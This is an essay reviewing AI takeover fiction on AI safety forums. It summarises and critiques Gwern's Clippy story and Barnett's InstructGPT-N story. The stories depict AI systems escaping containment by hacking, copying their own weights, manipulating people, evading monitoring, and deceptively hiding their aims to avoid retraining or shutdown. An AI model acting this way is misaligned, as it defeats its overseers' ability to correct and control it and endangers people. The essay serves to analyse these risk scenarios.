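# Short fictional AI takeover stories on AI safety forums, 2022 to 2025

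## What these stories are and the ideas they assume

AI takeover stories are short pieces of fiction in which an AI system escapes its makers' control and takes over the world. Between 2022 and 2025, writers published a number of them on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites that host much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI. The best-known stories are set in the near future and involve AI systems similar to those companies were already building. Readers have treated them partly as entertainment and partly as sketches of how a disaster could unfold.

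### The two forums

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning well. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog started in 2006 and written mainly by the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks. According to a history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content. AI has been one of its main subjects ever since.

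The Alignment Forum is smaller and stricter than LessWrong. "Alignment" is the work of making an AI system's goals fit what people want. The LessWrong team launched the forum in 2018 and still runs it on the same code and database as LessWrong. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, 50 to 100 people can post there without review, most of them at research groups or companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone else can submit a post for review or publish it on LessWrong, where a member may promote it to the Alignment Forum. Fiction can therefore appear beside technical papers, and Gwern's Clippy story and Joshua Clymer's U3 story are both marked as Alignment Forum posts.

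An unofficial 2024 survey of LessWrong users gives a rough idea of the readership. About half of the respondents lived in the United States, their median age was 31, and more than half worked or studied in computing, including the roughly 15% of all respondents whose field was AI. Only 279 people answered, on a site that counted over four million users the following year, so the respondents were probably regulars. Writers aimed the stories at these regulars, which helps explain why they could leave so much vocabulary undefined.

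### How large the genre is

A short takeover story describes invented events, gives its AI a name, and ends with people losing control. The closest, though not exact, match among LessWrong's tags, which are subject labels that users attach to posts, is *AI Risk Concrete Stories*. It covers "narratives that illustrate potential catastrophic scenarios involving advanced AI systems". On 30 May 2026 it had 48 posts, 46 of them from 2022 to 2025.

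Readers' votes are spread very unevenly across these stories. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, the U3 story, was posted on 7 February 2025 and has a net score of 426 points. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the Clippy story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, dates from 9 March 2022 and has 419. Gabriel Mukobi's ALICE story, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, was posted on LessWrong in February 2024 and has 298. Scores fall steeply after these three. Peter Barnett's *A Story of AI Risk: InstructGPT-N* (May 2022) has 24 points, DeLesley Hutchins's *A plausible story about AI risk* (June 2022) has 16, and one long piece from May 2023 with "fiction" in its title has minus 13.

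The figure of 48 overstates the size of the genre. It includes six instalments of a survey called *Catastrophic Risks from AI*, a link to a newspaper article about a British prime minister, a podcast episode, and two commentaries on *AI 2027*, a much longer scenario forecast from 2025. It also misses some stories, including *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* and *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)*, both from June 2023, which appear under a related LessWrong tag, *Threat Models (AI)*. Perhaps a dozen or two takeover stories found any audience. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, had 923 points by early 2025, more than twice the score of either leading story.

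### The ideas behind the plots

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world's important decisions against people's wishes. This need not involve robots or a war. Humanity could survive, in comfort or in misery, but would no longer have the final say.

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model if they have enough compute, the computing power used to train or run it. A thief could therefore steal the whole system by copying the weights, and a model that managed to copy its own weights to other computers could run outside its developer's control. Ten times as much compute can run roughly ten times as many copies, or train a larger successor, which is why the AI in a takeover story so often tries to take over other people's computers.

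Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call it hard or fast if it takes days or months, and slow if it takes years. The usual argument for a fast takeoff relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. For example, if the first new generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + ... months, which never exceeds 24. More generally, if the first generation takes time T and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of its predecessor, the total stays below T/(1 − r).

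The result depends on r. At 0.9 the same sum comes to ten years. If r is 1, because slow experiments or scarce chips cancel the gain from smarter researchers, the sum has no limit and progress continues at a steady pace. A fast-takeoff story assumes a low r, usually without arguing for it.

The speed of takeoff also affects how many actors matter. A fast takeoff makes it easier for one actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all the others. In a slow takeoff, a company six months ahead of its rivals has a somewhat better product, and the rivals' systems can still limit what it does. If the whole takeoff lasts six weeks, the same company finishes before its rivals begin. Stories with a fast takeoff therefore tend to have a single AI as the antagonist, while those with a slow takeoff tend to involve many companies, governments and AIs.

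The idea of a treacherous turn explains why nobody in the stories stops the AI early. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against people once it can win. A weak system that showed hostile aims would face retraining or deletion, so a hostile system with some foresight would hide them. Developers then learn little from tests during the weak phase, since a trustworthy system and a patient hostile one would both pass. The idea is also hard to dispute, because good behaviour cannot count against it. Clumsy early attempts could, since systems that were hostile but not yet clever would presumably try too soon and get caught. A story with no such early failures assumes that the AI goes from harmless to skilled at deception with little in between.

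### Forerunners, 2008 to 2021

Most of these ideas were in place by May 2008, when Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*. In the story, humans play the role that later writers gave to the AI. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern of bits. The bits form a picture, and another picture arrives every ten years. From these few pictures, physicists work out the laws of the senders' universe, and in time they become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computers. The senders turn out to think slowly and not be very intelligent.

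The humans decide to get out, and pretend to be stupid while they prepare. They study the aliens' psychology and talk them into granting Internet access, which takes about thirty alien minutes. They spend five more minutes learning the network protocols, then carry out some easy break-ins. Next they solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, send disguised orders to laboratories, and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of about sixty billion to one.

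Yudkowsky's stated moral was about how much an ideal reasoner could infer from very little evidence, but the story also invites readers to cheer on a treacherous turn from the point of view of those carrying it out. Arthur Frost adapted it for an animated video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the text. The story's weakness as a guide to real AI is that one side gets sixty billion years of thought for each year the other gets. Nearly any plan would work with that advantage, so the plot cannot show whether a far smaller one would be enough.

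Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that failure would probably not match the stock image of a malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. His alternative has two parts. In the first, which he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society ever better at getting what it can measure, which leads to a slow-rolling catastrophe. In the second, "going out with a bang", training produces patterns that try to expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems, until they dominate a system's behaviour and cause sudden breakdowns. The piece became one of the Alignment Forum's top-voted posts, but it has no characters and no named AI.

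Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted in March 2021, moves further from the lone villain. It contains several short stories in which humanity dies out through AI technology, although no single person or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" refers to a world with many powerful actors, and "robust agent-agnostic processes" are those, such as competition between firms, that continue whichever particular agents take part. If Critch is right, a story about one rogue AI is misleading even if every technical detail in it is correct, because shutting down that AI would leave the process running.

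Also in 2021, a research group called AI Impacts tried to turn such writing into a method. Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised an online workshop on 25 and 26 June at which participants wrote plausible future histories, or "vignettes", and criticised the implausible parts of each other's. The invitation included sample objections, such as whether the US government would really do nothing at that point in the plot. Participants did not need literary talent. *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) gives the group's reasons, chiefly to check that abstract views about the future, and extinction scenarios in particular, have at least one plausible concrete version. Writers were meant to revise their vignettes until complaints about realism subsided.

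Some of these stories are quite domestic. In a 2021 vignette credited only to "Katja" (presumably Grace), the AI of 2025 is a hand-sized disk named Pepi that recommends the omelette and advises its owner to start with the positives.

The workshop's most successful product was *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on year by year. He aimed for the most realistic detailed trajectory he could manage and meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." The instalment he posted in August 2021 stops at 2026, well short of any takeover. It drew 596 points, more than any of the takeover stories has. This method requires each year to follow from the last, but if each of five yearly steps were 70% likely given the one before, the whole path would have a probability of only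 about 17%. Kokotajlo accordingly claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed path that was clearly more plausible.

### Why readers asked for concrete stories

People on the forums still felt that something was missing. A reader had earlier asked Christiano why surprisingly little had been written about concrete ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Christiano was not sure, but offered some guesses. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so authors stay vague. Anyone with the right background will spot errors in a story written in a reasonable amount of time, which is demoralising, and the author may fear that others will use the errors to dismiss the underlying view. Writing such a story is slow, hard work, and its benefit is unclear. Many of the people most interested in the far future also expected a very fast takeoff, which left less to describe, and most of that had already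 been written.

That last guess now looks wrong, given how much Gwern and later writers found to tell about fast takeoffs. The worry about errors has held up better, and it comes up in nearly every dispute over whether such fiction can support an argument. Christiano still saw a use for stories. Because a story has to be specific, it shows a whole set of guesses at once and how together they could lead to a good or bad outcome.

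On 7 April 2022, four weeks after the Clippy story appeared, Yitz (2022), in *List of concrete hypotheticals for AI takeover?*, asked whether anyone had compiled posts describing in specific detail how an AI takeover could lead to extinction or vast suffering. Kokotajlo pointed to the AI Impacts collection, and Joseph Miller pointed to Gwern. Dagon was already writing a near-term disaster scenario when the question was posted. The thread received only 7 points and three answers, so it is weak evidence of popular demand. The hundreds of votes the Clippy story has received are better evidence, though people may have voted for its good prose as much as for a useful scenario.

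Miller found everything he had read "surprisingly abstract", even the Gwern piece he recommended, and sketched what he thought was the obvious concrete version. In it, someone tells Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time, to improve its own source code, trains a new version from the result, tests it, and keeps it if it scores better. They repeat this until it is amazing or "you are dead". Miller granted that Codex was not nearly good enough for this, but saw no reason why the loop would need a different kind of model.

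## Gwern's Clippy story (2022)

Gwern's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) has chip counts, dollar sums, a file size and a day-by-day diary. Few takeover stories contain so many numbers, so Miller's complaint that even this one was too abstract is strange. Gwern wanted to imagine a hard takeoff using only the kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about. The title plays on Clippy, the paperclip-shaped assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office, and on the forums' stock example of a dangerous AI, one that turns the world into paperclips because its makers gave it a silly goal. The chapter headings are spans of time, from "1 Second" to "1 Century", though the last three have nothing under them.

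### From "1 Second" to "1 Month"

The story opens with a tired researcher at MoogleBook, an invented technology company. A reviewer wants more runs of HQU, the researcher's system for discovering learning methods automatically. HQU produces programs, tests them on a huge range of simulated games, and favours changes that raise their score, called the reward. An international agreement, the Taipei Entente, requires developers to report any run above 50,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second). The new run stays under the limit, so he tells nobody. At "1 Minute" he has started it on 4,096 specialised chips and is on his way to the bars, expecting it to finish by the next afternoon.

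By "1 Hour", HQU is learning to navigate websites, write code and compete in games. It also learns that the general way to solve a problem is to get control of the environment. At some point it makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the gains compound. Gwern offers half a dozen possible causes, including a hardware fault that gives HQU too many resources, without settling on one.

In "1 Day", the longest of the early chapters, HQU "groks" a set of tasks at three in the morning. Grokking is when a model that already fits its training data suddenly learns the general rule behind it. The change appears as a small bump on the researcher's graphs, which nobody is watching. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It reads an old web text about an evil AI called Clippy, comes to act as though it were that AI, and escapes through a badly written web form. It does this by SQL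 injection, which means typing database commands into a box meant for ordinary text. It then copies its 50 terabytes of weights to the computer behind the website, and the alarms that should catch this do not go off.

From here on Gwern calls the AI Clippy. Clippy must decide whether to hide for years or act quickly, and its choice sets the pace of the rest of the story. Hiding would give it better odds of success if nobody has noticed its escape, but if somebody has, its only copy could easily be destroyed. The reader knows that the researcher is asleep, but Clippy can't be sure whether anyone has noticed, so it chooses speed. Gwern calls this the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes.

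"1 Week" runs from Friday to Friday:

- On Friday Clippy finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars, which lets it create coins undetectably, and it sells them.
- On Saturday it spends the money on rented compute, with synthetic faces for any video call a sales representative insists on.
- On Sunday it is burning $50 million an hour and searching software for a zero-day. It finds one in Linux, the operating system on most servers and small connected devices, and takes over a billion machines.
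- On Monday the copies, now called Clippæ, go after people. They bait security researchers into ruinous online quarrels, forge hateful posts in their victims' style, feed other users personalised ideologies, and train imitations of presidents.
- On Tuesday they break into a hedge fund's experimental supercomputer, and most of the botnet starts training a much larger successor.
- By Wednesday a few people have understood what is going on.
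- On Thursday some operators start shutting down parts of the Internet. Clippy2 finishes training the same day.

The only serious opponent, LevAIthan, appears on Monday. It is a government laboratory's model, a hundred times the size of HQU. The laboratory's professionally paranoid staff have split it into many sub-models, each below human level, that may communicate only in human-readable forms. LevAIthan notices the anomalies, slowly works its way up through its human checkpoints, and tells its managers to push the big red button. They lack the authority to do that, so they rerun the whole analysis to rule out a false alarm. During this audit, Clippæ sends hacked drones and bomb threats, and the building's emergency systems cut the power and blow the connections.

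By the second Friday there are 1,000 Clippy2s, at or above the level of the best human brains on almost everything. The Internet shutdown has knocked out the companies that obey regulators, but enough others remain for Clippy to continue. Nanomachines, loosely modelled on living cells and each running a tiny neural network, then kill people, and a long paragraph about human carelessness with nuclear weapons hints that these are detonated too. At "1 Month" the remaining long-range missiles launch, apparently to counter possible threats to Clippy from the stars.

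Just before the end, a narrator explains that Clippy2 does not really think or plan and is only a pile of numbers. When a reader asked whether Gwern meant this, Gwern replied that the passage mocks people who call such systems "just" one thing or another, and that whether a system really thinks or plans is irrelevant to safety unless it limits what the system can do.

### How HQU comes to act as Clippy

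The conversion takes up a few paragraphs of "1 Day", and the rest of the plot hangs on it.

HQU has already worked out that it is in training and that its reward comes from software running on computers much like its own. Then it reads the Clippy text. To predict the next word, a model has to work out what kind of character is speaking, and HQU does this very well. It notices that the fictional Clippy's history resembles its own: many random tasks, many data sets, and a few improvised safety measures. The idea "I am Clippy" slightly improves its predictions, so HQU keeps it and gives it a probability of 0.001%.

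Later HQU reads about a game in which an AI makes paperclips. It imagines itself in that role, as Clippy, seizing the computers that issue its reward, setting the reward as high as it likes, and taking over the world so that nobody can switch the machines off. HQU estimates the future reward from this ending and gets an enormous number. Gwern makes clear that HQU knows its makers never intended this and does not care.

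If an ordinary future is worth 1 and Clippy's ending is worth a billion, then a one-in-100,000 chance of being Clippy adds 10,000 to the expected total, which far outweighs everything else. (The billion is an illustration, as Gwern only calls the value astronomical.) HQU's estimates therefore favor actions it predicts Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and because HQU chooses its actions with some randomness, it sometimes takes them.

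Then HQU looks at what it has done. A Clippy would be more likely to act this way than a harmless system would, so HQU counts the behaviour as evidence. In Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by

P(action | Clippy) / P(action | not Clippy).

HQU's probability that it is Clippy goes from 0.001% to 0.1%, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 100. Gwern writes that the probability rises at "1 log odds per wallclock hour". If this is a natural logarithm, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every hour, and HQU would get from 0.1% to even odds in roughly seven hours. Instead, it escapes after reasoning that a hack, once observed, would leave almost no chance that it was anything but Clippy.

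### Whether the reasoning is sound

The expected-value step uses the wrong probability. Whether a takeover would be worthwhile depends on whether HQU could break out, keep control of the machines and collect the reward, not on whether it is "really" a character from a web page. Algon, a LessWrong commenter, suggested what is probably the best repair in the thread under *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, which is that HQU treats the text as a case study. Clippy took over and got a great deal of reward, and HQU is in a similar position, so it asks whether the same plan would work. The relevant probability is then the plan's chance of success.

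The repaired version is still a bet on a tiny probability of a vast reward, and several readers questioned the reward. Algon noted in another reply that the potential reward stays bounded if HQU discounts the future. jbash pointed out that ordinary computer number formats can represent infinity, and acgt suggested that an AI able to write in any reward it wants might not need to take over anything. The story addresses acgt's point, because HQU seeks control of the world to protect the machine that holds the score. Another reader doubted that HQU would maximise expected reward at all, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, which is different from giving a system the aim of maximising future reward. This objection seems to me more serious, because HQU has never received anything like the reward it imagines, so its estimate for the takeover is an extrapolation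 that training could not have corrected.

mlogan raised the matter of timing. HQU could equally suspect that it is a well-behaved AI, and it loses little by acting like one first, since the paperclip option stays open. The plot has a partial reply, because the run ends that afternoon and HQU may never run again.

The step in which HQU learns from its own behaviour is a known error, and Gwern's bibliography includes the paper that explains it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call it self-delusion. Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert will conclude, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens holds the prize. Now let the model choose. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it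 treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. In symbols, with θ for the winning box and a for the action, the model computes P(θ | a) = 1 when the right answer is

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½.

The "do" marks an action that the system chose without knowing θ. The action's effects can reveal something about θ, but the choice itself carries no information about what was already true. HQU makes the same mistake of treating its choice as evidence. It has learned from its reading that evil AIs hack and safe ones do not, which is a fair rule for judging other systems. But HQU picked its own action partly at random and partly because it was already considering the Clippy idea, so the rule should not change its estimate of 0.001%.

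Ortega and colleagues also warn against a shortcut in which a system assumes it will reach a goal and then infers which actions usually go with reaching it. Choosing a goal is itself an action, so it should not change what the system believes about its situation. HQU comes close to this shortcut when it asks "What Would Clippy Do?" before the break-in.

The error alone would not produce the steady climb in HQU's confidence. Suppose HQU picked each action exactly as often as its own beliefs predicted. Its confidence would rise after some actions and fall after others, and the average would stay at 0.001%. A standard result about such sequences limits the chance of its confidence ever reaching 50% to at most one in 50,000. The climb requires HQU to choose Clippy-like actions more often than it expects to, which it does because of the huge imagined reward. Both of the mistakes in Gwern's story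 are therefore needed, since the reward biases HQU's actions and HQU then treats those actions as evidence about itself.

HQU's reasoning has some merit. An AI's character consists partly of what it does, whereas the prize is in its box before anybody chooses. Ortega and colleagues make the related point that if the choice came first and determined the arrangement of the boxes, the choice really would settle the matter. Hacking its way out of a laboratory changes what kind of AI HQU is, so it may be Clippy from then on, though it would be wrong to infer that it had been Clippy all along.

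Gwern calls the idea a "delusional possibility", so he presumably knew that HQU was reasoning badly, and a plot can depend on bad reasoning. It is less clear whether this system would make this particular mistake. Ortega and colleagues showed that a model can learn either to treat its own actions as evidence or not to, depending on the error signals it gets in training. HQU trains on games with hidden information, and a card player who took its own bet as proof of a good hand would lose many of them. The story therefore needs HQU to have learned to avoid this mistake in games but to make it when reasoning about itself. Skills transfer unevenly, so this is possible. One commenter who found the conversion very implausible still asked Gwern to keep the page away from web crawlers, and whether such texts affect real models has since become a question for experiments.

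### Checking the compute

Gwern puts the training run at 4,096 chips for one day, with each chip worth at least eight ordinary devices, which makes at least 32,768 device-days. Clippy uses half of its billion machines for research over the first seven days, or 3.5 billion device-days. That is up to about 107,000 times as much, which fits the stated factor of "100,000× or so".

Seven days is an overestimate, since Clippy takes the billion machines on Sunday and Clippy2 is ready on Thursday. Four or five days is closer, which lowers the ratio to between 61,000 and 76,000. The difference hardly matters in a story that deals in factors of ten.

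HQU was about a hundredth the size of LevAIthan, so Clippy's total is 1,000 times the largest earlier run. Gwern concludes that Clippy now accounts for 90% of all the compute ever spent on the largest AI runs, but this does not follow. He has just correctly stated that if a total grows k-fold over some period, (k − 1)/k of it falls within that period. For k = 1,000 this is 99.9%, and 90% would need k = 10. Counting run by run gives nearly the same answer. If the record run used an amount C and the earlier records used a half of C, a quarter and so on, humanity's total is about 2C against Clippy's 1,000C, and Clippy's share is 99.8%. For that share to be 90%, humanity's large runs would have to add up to about 111C. This could be true if every period had dozens of runs near the record, but Gwern gives no such figure. The error doesn't hurt the plot, because it understates Clippy's share.

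In the story, a billion machines each simulate one second per second, so Clippy gains 31.7 years of experience every second, or about 114,000 years an hour. The arithmetic is correct, but a billion copies living one second each can't do what one mind does in 31.7 years, since they can't build on what the others learn until they exchange results. The humans in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* have a better kind of advantage because they can think one thought after another. Gwern also writes that Clippy2 is in some sense "7× smarter" because log(1,000) is about 7. That uses the natural logarithm. Base 10 would give 3 and base 2 would give 10, so the figure is best taken as a joke.

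The 50-terabyte file is a bigger problem. Sending it takes about 11 hours at 10 gigabits a second, which is fast for the kind of website that has an unprotected form, and HQU has only from some time after three in the morning until the afternoon. Clippy later makes compressed copies at 1% of the size so that they fit on ordinary smartphones, but each would still be 500 gigabytes, far more than the working memory of any phone on sale when Gwern wrote the story. The story is set in "20XX", though, and phones may have improved by then.

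The factor of 100,000 also ignores the network. It counts hijacked home computers as if they sat together in a data centre, but they must exchange their results over the Internet. An anonymous commenter with experience of supercomputers thought it absurd that Clippy could come within five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) of its original performance that way. If the commenter was right, the whole advantage disappears. Gwern answered that volunteers had trained small models over the Internet using about five times the usual compute, that simulated games split easily between machines, and that Clippy could always seize a supercomputer. A penalty of five to ten times would leave 10,000 to 20,000 times HQU's compute, or 100 to 200 times the largest earlier run, which is more than enough for the plot. But his evidence comes from small models, and Clippy2 is the largest model anyone has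 trained. By Gwern's own account, each exchange of updates takes several hours. At four hours each, Clippy2's two or three days of training would allow perhaps 12 to 18 updates, while ordinary training runs make many thousands. To make up for this, Gwern has Clippæ discover a better optimisation method by then.

### Research, luck and careless people

The bibliography has about 250 items, followed by a list of 77 Wikipedia articles. Gwern kept adding to it after the story came out, since it includes Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published three months later. Most of the story's individual elements have a real source. Researchers had used evolutionary search to build learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. They had also found that code-writing models produce worse code when the prompt contains subtle bugs, which is roughly how HQU guesses that a clumsy website will have other weaknesses.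 The Linux flaw is modelled on Dirty Pipe, a real vulnerability made public in the same month as the story. Gwern's rule that ten times the compute adds about 200 Elo points (Elo is the rating system used in chess) comes from work on board games. Under the standard Elo formula, a 200-point advantage gives a 76% chance of winning, close to the 75% in the text.

The papers do not support the size of the jumps. The title of the original paper on grokking limits the finding to "small algorithmic datasets", but Gwern uses the effect to give a general system a sense of self. Researchers in the story expect this to need models at least 100 times larger than their largest, and Gwern grants that a model as small as HQU would normally have little chance of it. HQU succeeds because large batches of data keep its training stable and because it "had a bit of luck".

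Clippy keeps getting lucky. Within days of starting to look, it finds an undetectable flaw in a currency worth billions, a Linux bug that gives full control, and a badly protected supercomputer of a kind that exists nowhere else. Gwern's defence, made in the argument over network speeds, is that Clippy has many possible paths and needs only one to work. This is reasonable for the hacking, where one bug can replace another. It is a weaker defence of the sudden gain in ability, because without that gain Clippy would not exist to try another path.

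The takeover depends at least as much on carelessness as on luck. The researcher keeps his run just under the reporting limit. The company gives a system in training live access to the Internet, because copies of websites go stale. Its filters remove politically sensitive terms from the training data but leave in stories about murderous AIs. Nobody reads the logs, and no alarm goes off when 50 terabytes leave the building. An effective limit on outgoing traffic would stop the takeover on its first night, whatever HQU had come to believe about itself.

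LevAIthan's keepers are the exception because they are careful. They lose because every safeguard puts a human in the loop, which slows the system. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits the speed of the whole. If Clippy had hidden for a few years, LevAIthan might have caught it.

### The argument over the references

One of the most detailed criticisms, which also appears on the Alignment Forum, came from a reader who knew most of the cited ideas and had read many of the papers. After several readings, they still could not work out how HQU is built, in particular how the evolutionary search, the component that outputs binary programs, and the programs that learn as they run nest inside one another. They asked why the run has a "critical batch size", an idea from ordinary gradient-based training, if evolution drives the outermost loop. They also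 asked why anyone in 20XX would go back to evolution, which Gwern himself calls about the stupidest optimisation process that works. Finally, they asked whether the HQU that reads the Clippy text loses its picture of the world when the run ends, if it is only one program in the middle of that run.

The text on Gwern's site answers the last question, since HQU copies its final weights from each episode into the next. That makes it harder to see what is left for the evolutionary search to do. The commenter's most useful question was whether anything from "1 Day" onwards needs this exotic design, or whether a very large model of a familiar type would do. If a familiar type would do, much of the technical detail in the opening isn't needed for the story. If not, Gwern is implying that the popular methods of 2022 could not produce a Clippy, an interesting claim that he never argues for. Nobody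 in the replies, including Gwern, supplied the missing description.

The replies focused instead on a single link. Gwern writes that HQU learns "implicit tree search à la MuZero". MuZero is DeepMind's game-playing system, and tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and counter-moves. LGS objected that MuZero's designers built the search in explicitly, so the linked paper does not show a network learning to search. nostalgebraist disagreed, arguing that the network learns to predict the better moves that the search supplies during training, so it may well learn to do some searching of its own. LGS asked for evidence of this and proposed testing whether the network could beat humans at Go with the built-in search switched off. The paper supports Gwern's claim only loosely, though the claim itself is not absurd.

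Others argued about the links as a whole. Jiro called them a Gish gallop, a debating trick that buries the opponent in more weak arguments than anyone can answer. Rob Bensinger thought this was a wild guess about Gwern's motives, and much of the exchange that followed was about the meaning of "plausible". Another reader replied more convincingly that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments for one conclusion, whereas Gwern gives one chain of events with a reference at each step. But the chain fails if any step fails, and a reference for each step does not show that one step leads to the next.

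Gwern hoped people would read the story twice, first assuming the jargon was made up and then finding out from the links how much of it was real. He was considering a reading mode for his site that hides the links until the reader reaches the end, and the site now has one.

The anonymous commenter, who worked on cryptography for a living, had also checked the cryptocurrency theft. The coin in the story relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a payment is valid without revealing its details, and the flaw lies in how the proofs handle floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions. The commenter said that nobody builds such proofs with floating-point numbers, which could turn a one-second calculation into one of minutes or hours, and that they use whole-number arithmetic instead. Gwern replied that he chose the flaw deliberately because cryptocurrency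 developers make stupid mistakes all the time. They do, but this would be a very odd mistake to make, as the commenter said. The commenter also suggested real bugs that would have served the plot better, and using one would mean changing only one sentence of the story.

*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a line-by-line rebuttal on LessWrong, raises an objection that would do more damage to Gwern's story. If a general-purpose model can find new exploits, then thousands of specialised models should have found them earlier, and the vulnerable machines would already be patched or controlled by someone else. Gwern's world seems to contain only one capable attacker. A commenter with strong views on computer security called this objection factually wrong, since companies find such bugs and sell them to governments, which keep them unpatched. Another respondent thought general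 models often beat specialised ones but accepted that it was somewhat implausible for a lone engineer to train Clippy in a world without many specialised rivals. The Taipei limit might explain why there are few large models, but it cannot explain a shortage of small ones like HQU.

Several readers thought Gwern had skipped the hard part. One asked what Clippy does once it has the whole Internet, since new machines need factories and factories need labour. Gwern answered that people kept missing the nuclear war and the synthesised plagues, and that he might have to add a section to "rub all that in". PoignardAzur had noticed both and agreed that Clippy could kill everybody on the story's assumptions, but argued that it would then have to keep mines, power stations and data centres running with whatever robots existed when people died.

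## Less-known forum stories of 2022 and 2023

In June 2022, three months after the Clippy story, Alexey Turchin, who posts as avturchin, published a very short scenario in which people build what the AI needs before it turns on them. This order of events makes it easier to answer PoignardAzur's worry about who would run the power stations once everybody is dead. Peter Barnett, DeLesley Hutchins and a user called Max H also wrote short posts about how AI could go wrong. The four posts got little attention, with 65 points and eight comments in total on LessWrong, and Barnett's has no comments.

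These stories deserve more attention, partly because they avoid what puts sceptics off. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blogger's essay on AI risk, lists three capabilities that writers tend to cite when explaining why an AI would take over: advanced nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement, and the power to convince anyone of anything. The blogger had expected to find more articles on specific scenarios, and found those that relied on these capabilities hard to reason about because each capability might run into physical limits. The stories by Barnett and Max H use none of the three, and have no escape, hack or pandemic. In Turchin's story, the route to power doesn't require any of these either.

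### Where the harmful aim comes from

Barnett had already described how an AI might develop a dangerous aim but found the description too abstract, and in May 2022 tried again with a specific AI, InstructGPT-N. InstructGPT was a language model that OpenAI had recently trained to follow instructions, and the "N" presumably stands for a later version.

In the story, developers first train a model to predict the next word. The training data includes a large part of the internet, every digitised scientific paper, all the code on GitHub, millions of novels and billions of lines of chat logs. The model learns a good deal about programming, human psychology and how companies train language models. It is still bad at answering questions, because it has learned to continue a text whether or not the text is right. For example, it writes like a beginner programmer if someone prompts it to imitate one.

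People then fine-tune the model, training it further on a narrower task. A person asks a question, rewards the answer according to how good it seems, and asks a follow-up. Barnett's sample conversations are about replacing the eggs in a vegan cake and how Newton's second law relates to F = ma. He posted the story six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which works in much the same way.

What matters for the plot is the procedure the model learns for choosing its answers. Barnett lists several that would all do well in training:

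- It follows rules of thumb and has no goal.
- It searches for the answer a human would like most.
- It searches for the answer with the highest expected reward.
- It does the same, but allows for the fact that the human is a contractor who trains AIs, and that it is the AI in question.
- It wants the world to be a certain way, and gives whatever answers will stop the trainers from switching it off or changing it, so that it can act on its own aim afterwards.

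Barnett argues that harder and more varied questions push a model away from the first procedure and toward some kind of search, which is more compact, because rules of thumb for everything would not fit into a limited number of weights. Among the searches, the fourth scores higher than the second or third because it can use what the model has read about the people who train AIs and their biases. A model therefore benefits from a concept of itself and its situation, even if no question mentions AI. Barnett adds that this concept is also true, and that a true hypothesis should gain probability as evidence comes in if training works roughly like Bayesian updating. Gwern's HQU formed its concept of itself in a similar way, but that concept was false.

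The fourth and fifth procedures give the same answers throughout training. This is the treacherous turn again, with an explanation of how it might start.

The model's harmful aim comes from one of its trainers, who likes flowers and gives slightly higher rewards to answers that would lead to more flowers in the world. The model starts to value flowers for their own sake, and from then on it does not care what else the trainers want. Barnett thinks the usual training method makes such accidents more likely. Human ratings are expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and the language model learns from the predictions. If an early version of the reward model is wrong, the language model may pick up a bad aim and keep it after the developers correct the reward model.

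For Barnett's account to work, the model has to settle on a preference for flowers early, then understand that it is in training before training wears the preference away. If it starts to value flowers before it understands this, it will push them on trainers who have no interest in them, earn less reward, and probably lose the preference. If it understands its situation first, it has no need to value flowers, because it can work out which trainer likes them and answer accordingly. A faulty reward model would make the timing easier, since it would overrate flowers in every conversation until somebody fixed it. Whether that leaves enough time is an empirical question that the story doesn't settle.

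Barnett is openly unsure whether training would produce a deceptive model. Harmful objectives far outnumber good ones, which makes a harmful one more likely. But a deceptive procedure has to reason about both its own aim and what the trainer wants, while an honest one only has to reason about what the trainer wants. The honest one is therefore simpler, and training may favour simple procedures.

A standard way to put numbers on simplicity is to halve a procedure's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. With N harmful objectives and k extra bits for each deceptive procedure, the harmful ones have more weight in total if

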